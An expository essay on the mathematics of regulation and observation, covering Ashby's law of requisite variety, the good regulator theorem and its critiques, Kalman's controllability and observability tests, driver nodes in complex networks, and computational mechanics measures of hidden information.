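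Ashby stressed that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It concerns possible arrangements of letters in a table, so no new device can overturn it. For the same reason, applying it to a particular machine, brain or government requires first establishing which disturbances lead to which outcomes.

### Small regulators and large systems

In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits. He can dictate 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Both figures are far below the divisions' combined ten million bits, so the law rules out complete regulation, whatever the general's ability.

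The general's first option is to look for constraint, Ashby's word for a situation in which fewer combinations occur than seem possible. The figure of ten million bits is correct only if the divisions move independently and in every possible way. If they keep to roads and follow a common plan, the true figure is lower. Repetition also lowers it, since an attack that comes at six every morning needs no new message. Because constraint reduces H(D), looking for it can achieve as much as hiring more signallers. But the general's orders could match all the enemy's manoeuvres only if the true variety of those manoeuvres were below 4 per cent of ten million bits.

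He can also tolerate more outcomes. Ashby defined success as keeping the outcome within a set of acceptable outcomes, which may be large. For example, a general who only has to keep the enemy on the far side of a river can ignore most of what they do there. In the nine-row table, R would need at least nine responses to hold the outcome to a single letter, but three might be enough if any of three letters were acceptable. Each doubling of the acceptable set reduces the variety that R needs by one bit.

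Ashby's last chapters describe a third way, amplification, in which a small regulator sets up a larger one. He treated making a regulator as a selection task whose size can be measured in bits. In the three-by-three table there are 27 possible rules for responding to the disturbance D, and exactly one always produces the outcome a. Selecting that rule takes log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. If the disturbances are equally likely, a machine that follows the rule then removes 1.58 bits of uncertainty on every play. After three plays it has removed as many bits as it took to select the rule, and after a hundred plays it has removed 158. Ashby applied the idea to the brain. An animal's genes need not contain a response to every danger if they can build a brain that learns responses.

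The law still applies with amplification, because the machine must receive 1.58 bits about D on each play. The general could choose ten commanders, each from a thousand officers, which takes about 100 bits, and leave the daily manoeuvres to them. Together the commanders would still need enough information and enough responses, and the general would have chosen them but not their individual decisions. Supervisors of AI agents now face a similar trade-off.

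The same consideration weakens Ashby's claim that Hitler's control over Germany, often called total, amounted under the law of requisite variety to "just 1 man-power". Ashby added that the future would have to test this. The figure is plausible for the decisions a dictator makes himself, but it leaves out what he achieves by choosing officials who regulate on his behalf, which is amplification in Ashby's sense.

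### The theorem of 1970

The law specifies how much variety a regulator needs but little about its internal structure. Ashby took up the question of structure with Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, whose title became a slogan, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that anyone who designs a successful regulator must make a model of the system, whether they intend to or not.

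They considered several definitions of a regulator's success. One was keeping the outcome within a set of good events, as when a hunter's shot hits a pheasant. Another was keeping the average squared error small. They chose a third, under which the best regulator makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible. Entropy has the advantage of applying to outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

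The proof starts from a system whose states S occur with known probabilities. The state and the regulator's response R together determine the outcome Z. A regulator is defined by p(R | S), the probability of each response in each state. The theorem states that, among the regulators that minimise the outcome's entropy H(Z), the simplest always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S.

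Ashby's butler can illustrate the argument if he now sees who has arrived and can also serve brandy. The guest is the state, the drink is the response, and the outcome is whether the guest is pleased. Suppose the butler sometimes gives Mr A sherry and sometimes whisky, and only one of them pleases him. The butler could make the outcome more predictable, and so lower H(Z), by always giving Mr A the drink whose result is more common across all his guests. His original policy was therefore not optimal. Under an optimal policy, every drink he might give a particular guest must have the same result.

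He could still toss a coin between gin and brandy for Mrs B, since she likes both. But the coin makes no difference to the outcome, so he can always pour gin instead. Once he has removed every such coin toss, the guest's identity determines the drink. Mr A gets sherry, Mrs B gets gin and Mr C gets sherry. Conant and Ashby called this function from guests to drinks a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same probabilities of outcomes, but only to keep the proof short. They acknowledged that an optimal regulator need not be a model, since it might choose some of its responses at random, but wrote that such regulators are "all unnecessarily complex". They concluded that the theorem had made model-building compulsory, and that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

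### What "model" means in the proof

A model ordinarily lets someone work out something about a system they cannot see directly. The butler's function does not, since it gives the same drink for Mr A and Mr C and nobody could use it to tell them apart. If every possible guest liked sherry, a butler who always poured sherry without looking at the guest would be an optimal regulator, and his constant response would count as a model of the guests.

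The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state, S. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this a central criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). Wentworth reads the original problem as giving the regulator some input from which it must choose a response. The proof instead lets the response depend directly on S, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. A device that copied the state to its output would qualify as a model. The assumption removes the main difficulty of regulating an opaque system, which is inferring its state.

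Low entropy need not mean a good result either. None of the butler's guests drinks whisky, so serving it to everyone displeases them all and makes H(Z) zero. A commenter on Wentworth's post made the same point with a city where random events defeat some attempts to keep the streets clean. If the regulator does nothing, the streets are always full of garbage, so the entropy is lower than if it tries to clean them. Wentworth replied that one can redefine the outcome so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising some measure of benefit, but he agreed that the 1970 proof does not work with his construction.

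The mathematician John Baez reported getting stuck on the paper because it did not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) judges the main theorem correct but trivial. This seems right, because the theorem shows that an optimal regulator gains nothing by acting at random when it can see the state, a much weaker claim than the original paper's title.

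The slogan remains in use despite the criticism. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* calls it a stronger version of the law of requisite variety. Alicea and colleagues describe a good regulator as having a one-to-one mapping to its system, but even the butler does not have one. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the use of the theorem to argue that machines are conscious, but accepts that regulation requires an internal model.

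The internal model principle of Francis and Wonham, a related result in control theory, supports a stronger claim in a narrower setting. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly regulates against a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

### When a regulator has to remember

In the first of two steps in his repair, Wentworth gave the regulator an input X that may only partly reveal the system's state, and changed the goal from minimizing entropy to maximizing expected utility, the average value of the results. The simplest optimal regulator's response then depends only on the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the system's states given X. It behaves as if it had first estimated the state, but it might use a lookup table that contains no estimate.

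In his second step, the regulator receives X, keeps a summary M, and loses access to X. It then receives further information Y, which affects the best response, and uses M and Y to choose a response. Wentworth showed that M must be equivalent to the posterior distribution over the system's states if four conditions hold. The regulator must make optimal decisions, receive its information in these separate stages, and store as little as it can without losing performance. The fourth condition is that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's states, the best response must differ between them for some value of Y.

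The last condition matters most. Suppose the butler reads a letter about the guest in the morning and may keep only a short note. If his only task will be to pour a drink, "sherry" is enough, and the note need not distinguish Mr A from Mr C. If he may also have to seat the guest next to a friend, the note must distinguish them. If he may face any task at all, it must preserve all the letter's information about who is coming. The result explains why a regulator with many possible tasks would need a model, but it holds exactly only for a regulator that makes perfect decisions and wastes no memory.

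### Models that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) dropped both the assumption that the regulator sees the full state and the restriction to the simplest regulators. They were responding to work in artificial life, where researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. In the paper, the agent and environment are deterministic machines that interact in discrete steps. The agent's state determines its action, which together with the environment's state determines what the agent senses next.

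An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of joint states that the system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues call this smaller set a regulating set.

Virgo and colleagues then define beliefs from the regulating set. When the agent is in a particular state, an observer may interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that agent state. For example, if a thermostat's regulating set pairs "heater on" only with temperatures from 19 to 23 °C, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is in that range whenever the heater is on. They proved that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent senses, and that an agent is a good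 regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way.

The theorem holds for every good regulator because its definition of a model requires so little. Even a doorstop satisfies it, though a doorstop has only one state and so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, much as Ashby said of memory. Their theorem therefore gives an engineer no reason to expect a separate component inside the agent that represents its surroundings.

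### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) asked whether an outsider could extract a model of the environment from a capable agent's behaviour. Their agent accepts many different goals, and their method uses only the agent's choices.

Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes and an outsider wants to learn that figure from the agent. He gives the agent a goal that it can meet either by going left first and having the door open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or by going right first and having it open more than k times. A competent agent goes right when k is below about 70 and left when k is above that. By varying k, the outsider can find this switching point without seeing the door or looking inside the agent. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives an approximate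 table of how the environment works.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, sets out the original assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and does not act at random. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the estimate is then at most

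√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with even odds and an agent within 10 per cent of the best possible performance, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps.

The method assumes that an agent is nearly optimal at every long goal. No real agent is, so Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents that broke this assumption. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though most environments in which people use AI have far more than 20 states.

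Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part, and showed that a much smaller family of goals is enough. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumed good average performance over a set of test goals instead of competence at every goal. When the agent cannot see the whole state, good performance no longer guarantees that an outsider can recover the environment's hidden rules, but it does require the agent's memory to distinguish past experiences that call for clearly different predictions on the tests.

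Nayebi's result also covers the case of the butler who pours sherry with his eyes shut. If all an agent's goals end after one step, a constant response may be good enough, and the agent needs no accurate model. With longer and more varied goals, the agent must make more distinctions, but only those that affect its success. An agent that performs well on every test may therefore have no information about parts of its environment that the tests never required it to distinguish.

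## 1960 to 2013: testing whether a system can be observed and steered

In 1960, Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* gave engineers short calculations for testing whether a system can be observed and controlled. These tests need only three matrices, whereas Moore's experimenter had to search for a revealing sequence of inputs and Ashby's law required a full table of outcomes. Kalman took Shannon's theory of communication as his model and hoped to find equally general laws of control, including how much information a given kind of control requires. His tests apply to linear systems whose mechanism the engineer already knows, so they do not address how to identify an unknown mechanism.

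### The two tests

The state of such a system is a list of n numbers, x. In discrete time the system follows two equations:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The matrix A determines how the present state variables combine to produce the next ones. B determines how the inputs u act on the state, and C determines which state variables, or mixtures of them, appear in the output y. "Linear" means that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Few real machines are exactly linear, but many are nearly linear around their normal working point, as an aircraft is in level flight.

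An observer with one sensor who applies no input reads Cx(0), then CAx(0), then CA²x(0), and so on. Each reading is an equation in the n unknown numbers of the starting state. He can solve for them exactly when n of the equations are independent, which means that the matrix

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

has rank n. Here semicolons separate the rows, and the rank is the number of independent rows. Kalman proved that if one reading adds no independent equation, no later reading will either. An observer with perfect instruments therefore recovers the state within n readings or never.

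The choice of inputs doesn't affect this test, because a known input adds a known amount to each reading, which the observer can subtract. In Moore's four-state machine, by contrast, every possible first input destroyed some of the evidence.

The test for control has the same form. If the system starts from zero, its state after n steps is a mixture of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B, and the controller sets the proportions by choosing the inputs. He can reach every state exactly when

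R = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n. Kalman's own definition required only that a controller be able to bring every state to zero, but for the systems he considered this comes to the same thing.

### One visible variable and one hidden

Take a system with two variables, of which the observer sees only the first:

A = [[2, e], [0, 0.5]], C = [1, 0].

At each step the first variable doubles and gains e times the second, while the second halves. If the starting values are x1 and x2, the first two readings are y0 = x1 and y1 = 2·x1 + e·x2. The matrix O is [[1, 0], [2, e]], which has rank 2 unless e is zero. If e is zero, the second variable never affects the first, and no number of readings will reveal it. Otherwise the observer can calculate

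x2 = (y1 − 2·y0)/e.

When e is zero, the starting states (1, 3) and (1, 300) produce the same readings forever. Their difference, (0, 297), belongs to the unobservable subspace, the set of starting states that produce an output of zero at every step without any input. Two states produce the same readings exactly when their difference lies in this subspace. The observer's partition therefore divides the states into parallel lines, one for each value of the first variable.

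The hidden variable is harmless here because it halves at every step. If it doubled instead, it could grow until the machine broke while the visible variable looked normal. Gilbert (1963) pointed out that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can detect by measuring the available outputs.

A system's inputs may also be unable to control some parts of it. In one of Kalman's examples, a single input drives two identical units that decay towards zero. If the input acts on both equally, it can raise or lower them together but has no effect on the difference between them. Starting from zero, the controller can reach only the states in which the two units are equal, and these form the controllable subspace. An engineer who wrote down only how the input affects the sum of the two units would cancel a common factor in the equation, leaving no sign of the second unit.

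Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) showed that a linear system's input-output relations determine only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. This is the linear counterpart of the result that a finite machine's behaviour determines only the smallest machine that produces it.

Whether a system can be controlled can also depend on the timing of inputs. A constant push that lasts exactly one full swing of an ideal pendulum leaves the pendulum as it was. A controller who can change the push only once per swing therefore has no control over the pendulum, but slightly shortening the interval would give them control. Kalman worked out which intervals cause this failure.

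### Duality

Exchanging the rows and columns of a matrix gives its transpose, written with a superscript T. The transpose of O is the matrix R for a system with dynamics Aᵀ and input matrix Cᵀ. The original system is therefore observable exactly when this second system is controllable. Kalman called this the principle of duality.

He discovered this duality while working on Wiener's filtering problem, which is how best to separate a signal from noise. It let him solve the problem with methods he had developed for control, because a rule for bringing a system to zero in the fewest steps also yields a rule for estimating the mirror system's state from the fewest readings. The estimator runs a copy of the system's equations beside the real system, predicts the next reading, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the error. The copy is a model of the system, and it is there only because the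 engineer builds it in, whereas Conant and Ashby later claimed that every good regulator must contain such a model.

A controller that cannot see the state can use an estimate of it instead. Kalman's main theorem is that a system with one input and one output has a regulator that minimises the accumulated squared error exactly when the system is both controllable and observable.

### Passing by a thousandth

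Kalman's test gives the same result for e = 0.001 as for e = 1, but errors in the readings affect the estimate of x2 far more when e is 0.001. Suppose e is 0.001 and the system starts at (1, 3). The exact readings are 1 and 2.003, and the formula correctly gives x2 = 0.003/0.001 = 3. If the second reading is too high by 0.001, the formula gives 4. If the first reading is too high by 0.001, it gives 1. The calculation multiplies errors in the second reading by 1,000 and errors in the first by 2,000.

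Taking more readings helps only a little. If each reading has an independent random error of the same typical size, two readings give the starting value of x2 with a typical error about 2,200 times that size. An endless series of readings would reduce that factor only to about 1,300. As with Moore's machine, the present state is easier to find than the starting state. Because x2 halves at every step, the error in its current value after ten steps is roughly the size of the sensor noise, provided nothing else has disturbed x2.

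Control theorists use a matrix called the Gramian to measure how close a system is to failing the test. For N readings, the observability Gramian is

W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + … + (Aᵀ)ᴺ⁻¹CᵀCAᴺ⁻¹.

For any starting state x, xᵀWx is the sum of the squares of the readings that x produces. In the example, this sum over two readings is 5 for the state (1, 0) and 0.000001 for (0, 1). The smallest eigenvalue of W is the sum for the least visible state of length 1, about 0.0000002 here. One divided by the square root of that eigenvalue is about 2,200, the factor by which the noise grew.

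The inverse of the controllability Gramian gives the minimum energy, measured as the sum of squared inputs, needed to steer a system to each state (*Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics*, 2016). *Benchmarking measures of network controllability on canonical graph models* (2017) uses the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue to score how easily a controller can steer a whole network.

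In the corresponding control example, the input acts on the first variable, which passes a thousandth of its value to the second. To move the second variable from 0 to 1 in two steps and leave the first at 0, the controller must apply an input of 1,000 and then one of −2,000. The square root of the energy is again about 2,200, and the first variable reaches 1,000 after the first step.

Few machines could supply or withstand such inputs. Kalman had already considered systems with limited inputs. If a variable doubles at every step and the controller's inputs must stay between −1 and 1, the controller can return the variable to zero only from starting values between −1 and 1, even though the system passes the rank test.

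Kalman ended his paper by asking whether observability and controllability could be expressed as numbers, perhaps related to Shannon's rate of information. The Gramian provides such numbers, but researchers didn't work out how many bits a controller needs until around 2000.

### Nonlinear systems

In the published discussion of Kalman's paper, a Soviet participant, Rozonoer, objected that a theory without nonlinear results could not be general. Kalman agreed that basically nothing was known about nonlinear systems at that level of generality. Hermann and Krener (1977) provided the standard nonlinear extension, which nLab's *controllability and observability* lists beside Kalman's founding paper.

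Their version of the observability test measures how the output and its successive rates of change respond to small changes in the state. A state that passes can be distinguished from nearby states, but perhaps not from distant ones. For example, suppose a meter shows the square of a constant x. The test succeeds at x = 3 because any small change in x changes the reading, even though x = −3 gives the same reading. At x = 0 the test fails. A result therefore holds only near the state where it was computed, and it can again depend on the choice of inputs.

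A linear approximation can also make a controllable system look uncontrollable. A stationary car cannot move directly sideways, so its linear approximation fails the control test. But a driver can still park it in a space alongside by combining turns.

Nonlinear systems had no standard Gramian when *Noise Response Data* proposed one. This Gramian equals the covariance of the uncontrolled system's fluctuations under random noise, so the system is easiest to steer in the directions in which noise moves it most. The limits of local results also affect language models, which researchers have studied using control theory since 2023.

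### Driver nodes in large networks

Biologists often know which genes affect which others but not how strongly, so they cannot fill in the matrix A. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) avoided this problem by using structural controllability, a concept from the 1970s. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of strengths for its links passes Kalman's test. Almost every other choice then passes too, and the exceptions require exact coincidences among the strengths.

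Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of driver nodes, the nodes that must receive independent inputs for a controller to steer the whole network. Checking every set would take 2ᴺ − 1 tests for N nodes. They proved that one can find the answer much faster from a maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two links share a starting node or an end node. The driver nodes are those that no link in the matching points to. If there are none, one input is still necessary.

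In a chain of four nodes, all three links belong to the matching, so only the node at the head of the chain needs an input. In a star, where a hub points to three other nodes, all the links start at the hub, so the matching can include only one. The controller must drive the hub and two of the other nodes. An input to the hub alone cannot steer the other three nodes independently, just as Kalman's shared input could not separate two identical units.

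Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Share that must be driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| *E. coli* gene regulation | 1,550 | 89.1% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Trust between users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

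"Controllability of complex networks" (2011) reported that a controller would need to drive about 80 per cent of the nodes in a gene regulatory network, but only a few people in some social networks. These driver nodes tended not to be hubs. Sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links per node needed the most driver nodes.

The share of driver nodes seemed to depend mainly on how many links enter and leave each node. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept those numbers fixed, the share usually changed little. In a smaller yeast network, it fell from 82.1 to 81.1 per cent. But there were large exceptions, such as the Slashdot network, where it rose from 4.5 to 27.8 per cent.

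### Objections to the count

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, accepted the mathematics of Liu and colleagues' model but disputed its assumption that a node without outside influence never changes unless the data include a link from the node to itself. Real nodes usually change on their own. Proteins break down, for example, and neurons return to a resting level. The equations represent such decay as a self-link. If every node has one, the self-links form a maximum matching that points to every node, and a single input is enough to control any network.

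That input may have to act on many nodes at once. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) therefore distinguishes driver nodes from driven nodes, and notes that a network can have one driver node connected to all of its nodes. Cowan and colleagues showed that the input need only act on a smallest set of nodes from which every other node can be reached by following links.

Cowan and colleagues did not think anyone could run a power grid this way. They called the single-input conclusion unreasonable for real networks and argued that engineers should instead check whether a system is almost uncontrollable or almost unobservable. For example, if two nodes keep 0.5 and 0.501 of their value at each step, a shared input can control both in theory, but the margin is again only 0.001. They also pointed out that reaching a state is easier than staying there. To hold several quantities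 at chosen values, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as quantities.

The figure of 80 per cent for genes also seemed to conflict with experiments. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, noted that biologists had turned mammalian cells, which have about 30,000 genes, from one type into another by overproducing one to five regulatory proteins. Liu and colleagues replied that reprogramming moves a cell between stable states, whereas their figure was for moving it from any state to any other. If one gene regulates many others, and those others don't need to be controlled independently of each other, controlling that one gene is enough.

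They also attributed part of the figure to incomplete maps. If there were ten times as many regulatory links as the maps showed, they estimated that the share of driver nodes would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. This resolves the conflict with the experiments, but it also makes the 80 per cent figure weak evidence of how hard cells are to control for any medical purpose.

Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested whether a wiring diagram predicts control in Boolean networks, whose nodes are either on or off and follow logical rules. Such a network has a finite number of states, so for small examples they could list every state and find which ones a controller could reach by flipping chosen nodes. In one three-node network, the first node affects the other two, and the second also affects the third. The structural method predicts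 that controlling the first node is enough to control the whole network. Gates and Rocha found 64 sets of rules that fit this wiring, and the prediction was right for only 8 of them. Some rules ignore one of their inputs, but even among the 20 sets in which every link mattered, the prediction was right for only 4.

In their models of real cells, the structural method selected too few nodes in one case and too many in another. For a 12-node model of cell division in yeast, it selects only cell size. By flipping that node, a controller could reach on average about 2 per cent of the network's states and 19 per cent of its attractors, the patterns into which it settles. Moving between all the attractors required controlling four nodes. For a 17-node model of fruit-fly development, the method selects four nodes, but three are enough to move between all the attractors. These results are strong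 evidence against using a wiring diagram alone to decide where to intervene in a cell, though they don't refute the theorems about linear networks.

### When the calculation fails

A linear network can pass Kalman's test and still be impossible to steer in practice. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, calculated minimum-energy inputs for random networks whose nodes had dynamics of their own, so that one input was enough in theory. They used ordinary 16-digit computer arithmetic and counted a run as successful if it ended within a millionth of the target. Control always failed when few nodes had inputs, and almost always succeeded once somewhat more than a fifth of the nodes had them.

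Rounding errors have the same effect here as sensor noise in the two-variable example. Calculating the inputs requires inverting the Gramian, which gets exponentially closer to having no inverse as the network grows or the number of inputs falls. This happens even in a simple chain steered from its first node, where R is the identity matrix, the best possible result on Kalman's test. Extra digits of precision help little because the problem worsens so fast.

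Sun and Motter also showed that the path to a nearby state can be very long. A driver who wants to be one metre further back while moving forward at the current speed has to reverse past that point and accelerate again. In networks of 100 nodes with 15 inputs, the average path to a target only 0.01 away was about 100,000 long. Such a path would leave the region where a linear approximation to a nonlinear system is valid.

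Part of the failure came from the formula they used. *Global network control from local information* (2025) describes a method that avoids inverting the Gramian and works even when the inverse is hard to compute, though it performs better when the Gramian is easier to invert. The difficulty also depends on the direction in which the system is steered. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found that the number of driver nodes strongly affects how much control energy and observational uncertainty vary between directions.

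### Where to put the sensors

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, used a similar method to choose sensors. They drew an arrow from variable A to variable B whenever B appears in the equation for A, because measurements of A then carry information about B. They divided the diagram into groups in which every variable can be reached from every other by following arrows. If no arrow enters a group from outside, at least one variable in it needs a sensor, since measurements elsewhere carry no information about the group. In the biochemical reaction systems they studied, one sensor in each group without incoming arrows was also sufficient.

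*Observability of Complex Systems: Finding the Gap* supports the first half of this result. It examines a model of a cell signalling pathway with 100 state variables and 84 unknown parameters. In each of 100 random selections of 50 sensors, some starting values could not be recovered. All of them belonged to variables that affect no others, which are the variables that need their own sensors under Liu and colleagues' rule.

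The sufficiency claim is weaker in practice, because the rule treats a link of strength 0.001 the same as a link of strength 1. *Dynamic Sensor Selection for Biomarker Discovery* found that in a 13-variable model of the cell cycle, using only a few sensors left the observability matrix close to losing rank, and adding sensors moved it further from that point.

*A nonlinear graph-based theory for dynamical network observability* (2018) warns that results from treating every link as constant may not hold for nonlinear systems. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* illustrates the problem with the Rössler system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. A sensor on any one of the variables x, y and z should be enough to observe the system if all its links are counted, but z is no longer a suitable place for a sensor if one link whose strength varies is left out.

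The equation for z shows why. It is dz/dt = b + z(x − c), where b and c are constants, so an observer who measures z can recover x only as

x = c + (dz/dt − b)/z.

In the system's usual chaotic regime, z is close to zero most of the time, so dividing by it magnifies measurement errors.

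## 1989 to 2010: how a system's outputs conceal its state

A system's outputs can conceal its state even from an observer with perfect instruments, endless data and unlimited computing power. Different states can produce the same output, several variables can store a fact jointly, and chaotic motion can put detail beyond the reach of coarse measurements. From 1989, physicists developed ways to measure, in bits, how much of a system's stored information never shows in its later behaviour. In 2010, two researchers at Indiana University proposed a way to divide up the information that several variables hold together, and theorists still disagree about one of its terms. An observer with limited computing power misses still more, which matters later for neural networks.

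### Merging, joint storage and dispersal

The lamp box merges its states in pairs. A sealed box containing a die, with a display that shows only "odd" or "even", merges its states in threes. The die's six equally likely faces have an entropy of 2.58 bits. The display supplies 1 bit, and the other 1.58 bits stay hidden however often the observer reads it. If a box's state changes over time, later readings can sometimes distinguish merged states, but not once those states have led to the same next state.

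In joint storage, no single variable carries the information. Let X and Y be two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let Z be X xor Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ and 0 when they match. If X is 0, Z equals Y, and if X is 1, Z is the opposite of Y. Either way Z is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so learning X leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about Z. Learning Y alone does no better, but learning both removes all of it:

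I(X; Z) = 0, I(Y; Z) = 0, I(X, Y; Z) = 1 bit.

More data does not help an observer who checks one variable at a time. A million paired readings of X and Z would only strengthen the evidence that they are unrelated. If there are twenty coins and Z records whether the number of heads is odd, even nineteen of the results give no information about Z. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare this with sending two letters, one encrypted and one explaining how to decrypt it, neither of which conveys the message alone. Superposition, in which a neural network stores features across shared neurons, raises a related difficulty.

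Dispersal can occur in a system with only one variable. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 doubles at every step, dropping any whole-number part, and a display shows 1 if x is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. The display then shows the first digit of x after the point in binary, and each doubling moves every digit one place to the left. If x starts at 0.01101…, the display shows 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Each later digit is at first too fine a detail for the display to show. It moves left until it is displayed once, and the next doubling removes it from the number. In reversible chaotic systems, the digit remains in another variable as ever finer detail.

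After ten readings, the observer knows the starting value to within 1/1,024 but the current value only to within ½. In Moore's machine, the present state was easier to find than the starting state. If the starting digits are random, the observer can predict the next reading no better than chance, however long they watch, even though the rule is exact and they know it.

### Causal states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young's *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989) answered the question of how much of a system's past an observer of its outputs needs to remember, and began the field of computational mechanics. The observer applies no inputs and has only the statistics of an endless output sequence, called a process. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) restates the definitions.

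Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A causal state is a set of all pasts equivalent to one another. An observer who knows only the current causal state can predict the future as well as one who remembers the whole past. The method resembles Calude and colleagues' construction of the smallest machine, but it merges histories instead of states and compares the probabilities of outputs.

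The statistical complexity, Cμ, is the entropy of the causal states. It is the least information that a model must store to predict the process as well as possible. The excess entropy, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. The causal state S captures everything that the past and future share, so E is also the mutual information between S and the future:

E = I(S; future) = Cμ − H(S | future).

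The last term, the crypticity χ, measures "how much stored information is hidden from observations" (*How Hidden are Hidden Processes?*, 2011). More exactly, it is the uncertainty about the present state that remains after seeing every future output but no past ones.

### Two processes with the same memory

The golden mean process prints 0s and 1s and never prints two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, and after a 0 it is always 1. The name comes from the number of permitted sequences, which grows by a factor close to the golden ratio with each extra symbol. Only the last symbol affects the future, so the process has two causal states: A, after a 1, and B, after a 0. It moves from A to B half the time and always returns from B to A at the next step. It therefore spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B, and its statistical complexity is

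Cμ = −(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) = 0.3900 + 0.5283 = 0.9183 bits.

To find the excess entropy, cut the sequence at a random point. The symbols on either side of the cut are 1 and 1, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, each with probability ⅓. Everything that the past and future share passes through this pair, because no earlier symbol affects the future once the last one is known. Each symbol has an entropy of 0.9183 bits by itself, and the pair has log₂ 3 = 1.5850 bits, so

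E = 0.9183 + 0.9183 − 1.5850 = 0.2516 bits

χ = 0.9183 − 0.2516 = 0.6667 bits.

Nearly three-quarters of the information the process stores never shows in its later outputs. Suppose an observer sees every symbol after the cut but none before it. If the first symbol is 0, the process was in A at the cut, because B never prints 0. If the first symbol is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, A and B are equally likely and the observer lacks 1 bit. Later symbols can't supply that bit, because the process is in A after the 1 whichever state it came from. On average the observer lacks ⅔ × 1 = 0.667 bits, all of it lost because the two states merge.

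The state at the cut is hidden only in a narrow sense. An observer who starts watching at the cut cannot find out which state the process was in then, but after one symbol he knows the current state and can keep track from then on. Anyone who was watching before the cut knew the state all along.

The even process has the same two states with the same probabilities, and differs only in its symbols. From A it prints 0 and stays, or prints 1 and moves to B, with probability ½ each. From B it always prints 1 and returns to A. Its 1s therefore come in blocks of even length between the 0s. A latecomer can tell which state the process was in when he arrived by counting the 1s before the first 0 he sees. It was in A if the count is even, including zero, and in B if the count is odd. Because he can always identify the state this way, the crypticity is zero and the excess entropy equals the full 0.918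 bits.

The difference comes from the two transitions into state A. In the golden mean process, both produce a 1. In the even process, the transition from A produces a 0 and the one from B produces a 1, so the symbol and the new state together identify the old state. The even process looks more complicated by another common measure, the number of recent symbols needed to predict it. One symbol is enough for the golden mean process, but no fixed number is always enough for the even process, because a long run of 1s may have begun before the earliest of them.

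Ellison and colleagues thought a third example, the random insertion process, was closer to the typical case. The process tosses a fair coin and prints the result. If the result is 0, it prints another random bit. In either case, it then prints a 1.

| Process | Stored (Cμ) | Shared by past and future (E) | Hidden (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits | 0 |
| Golden mean | 0.918 bits | 0.252 bits | 0.667 bits |
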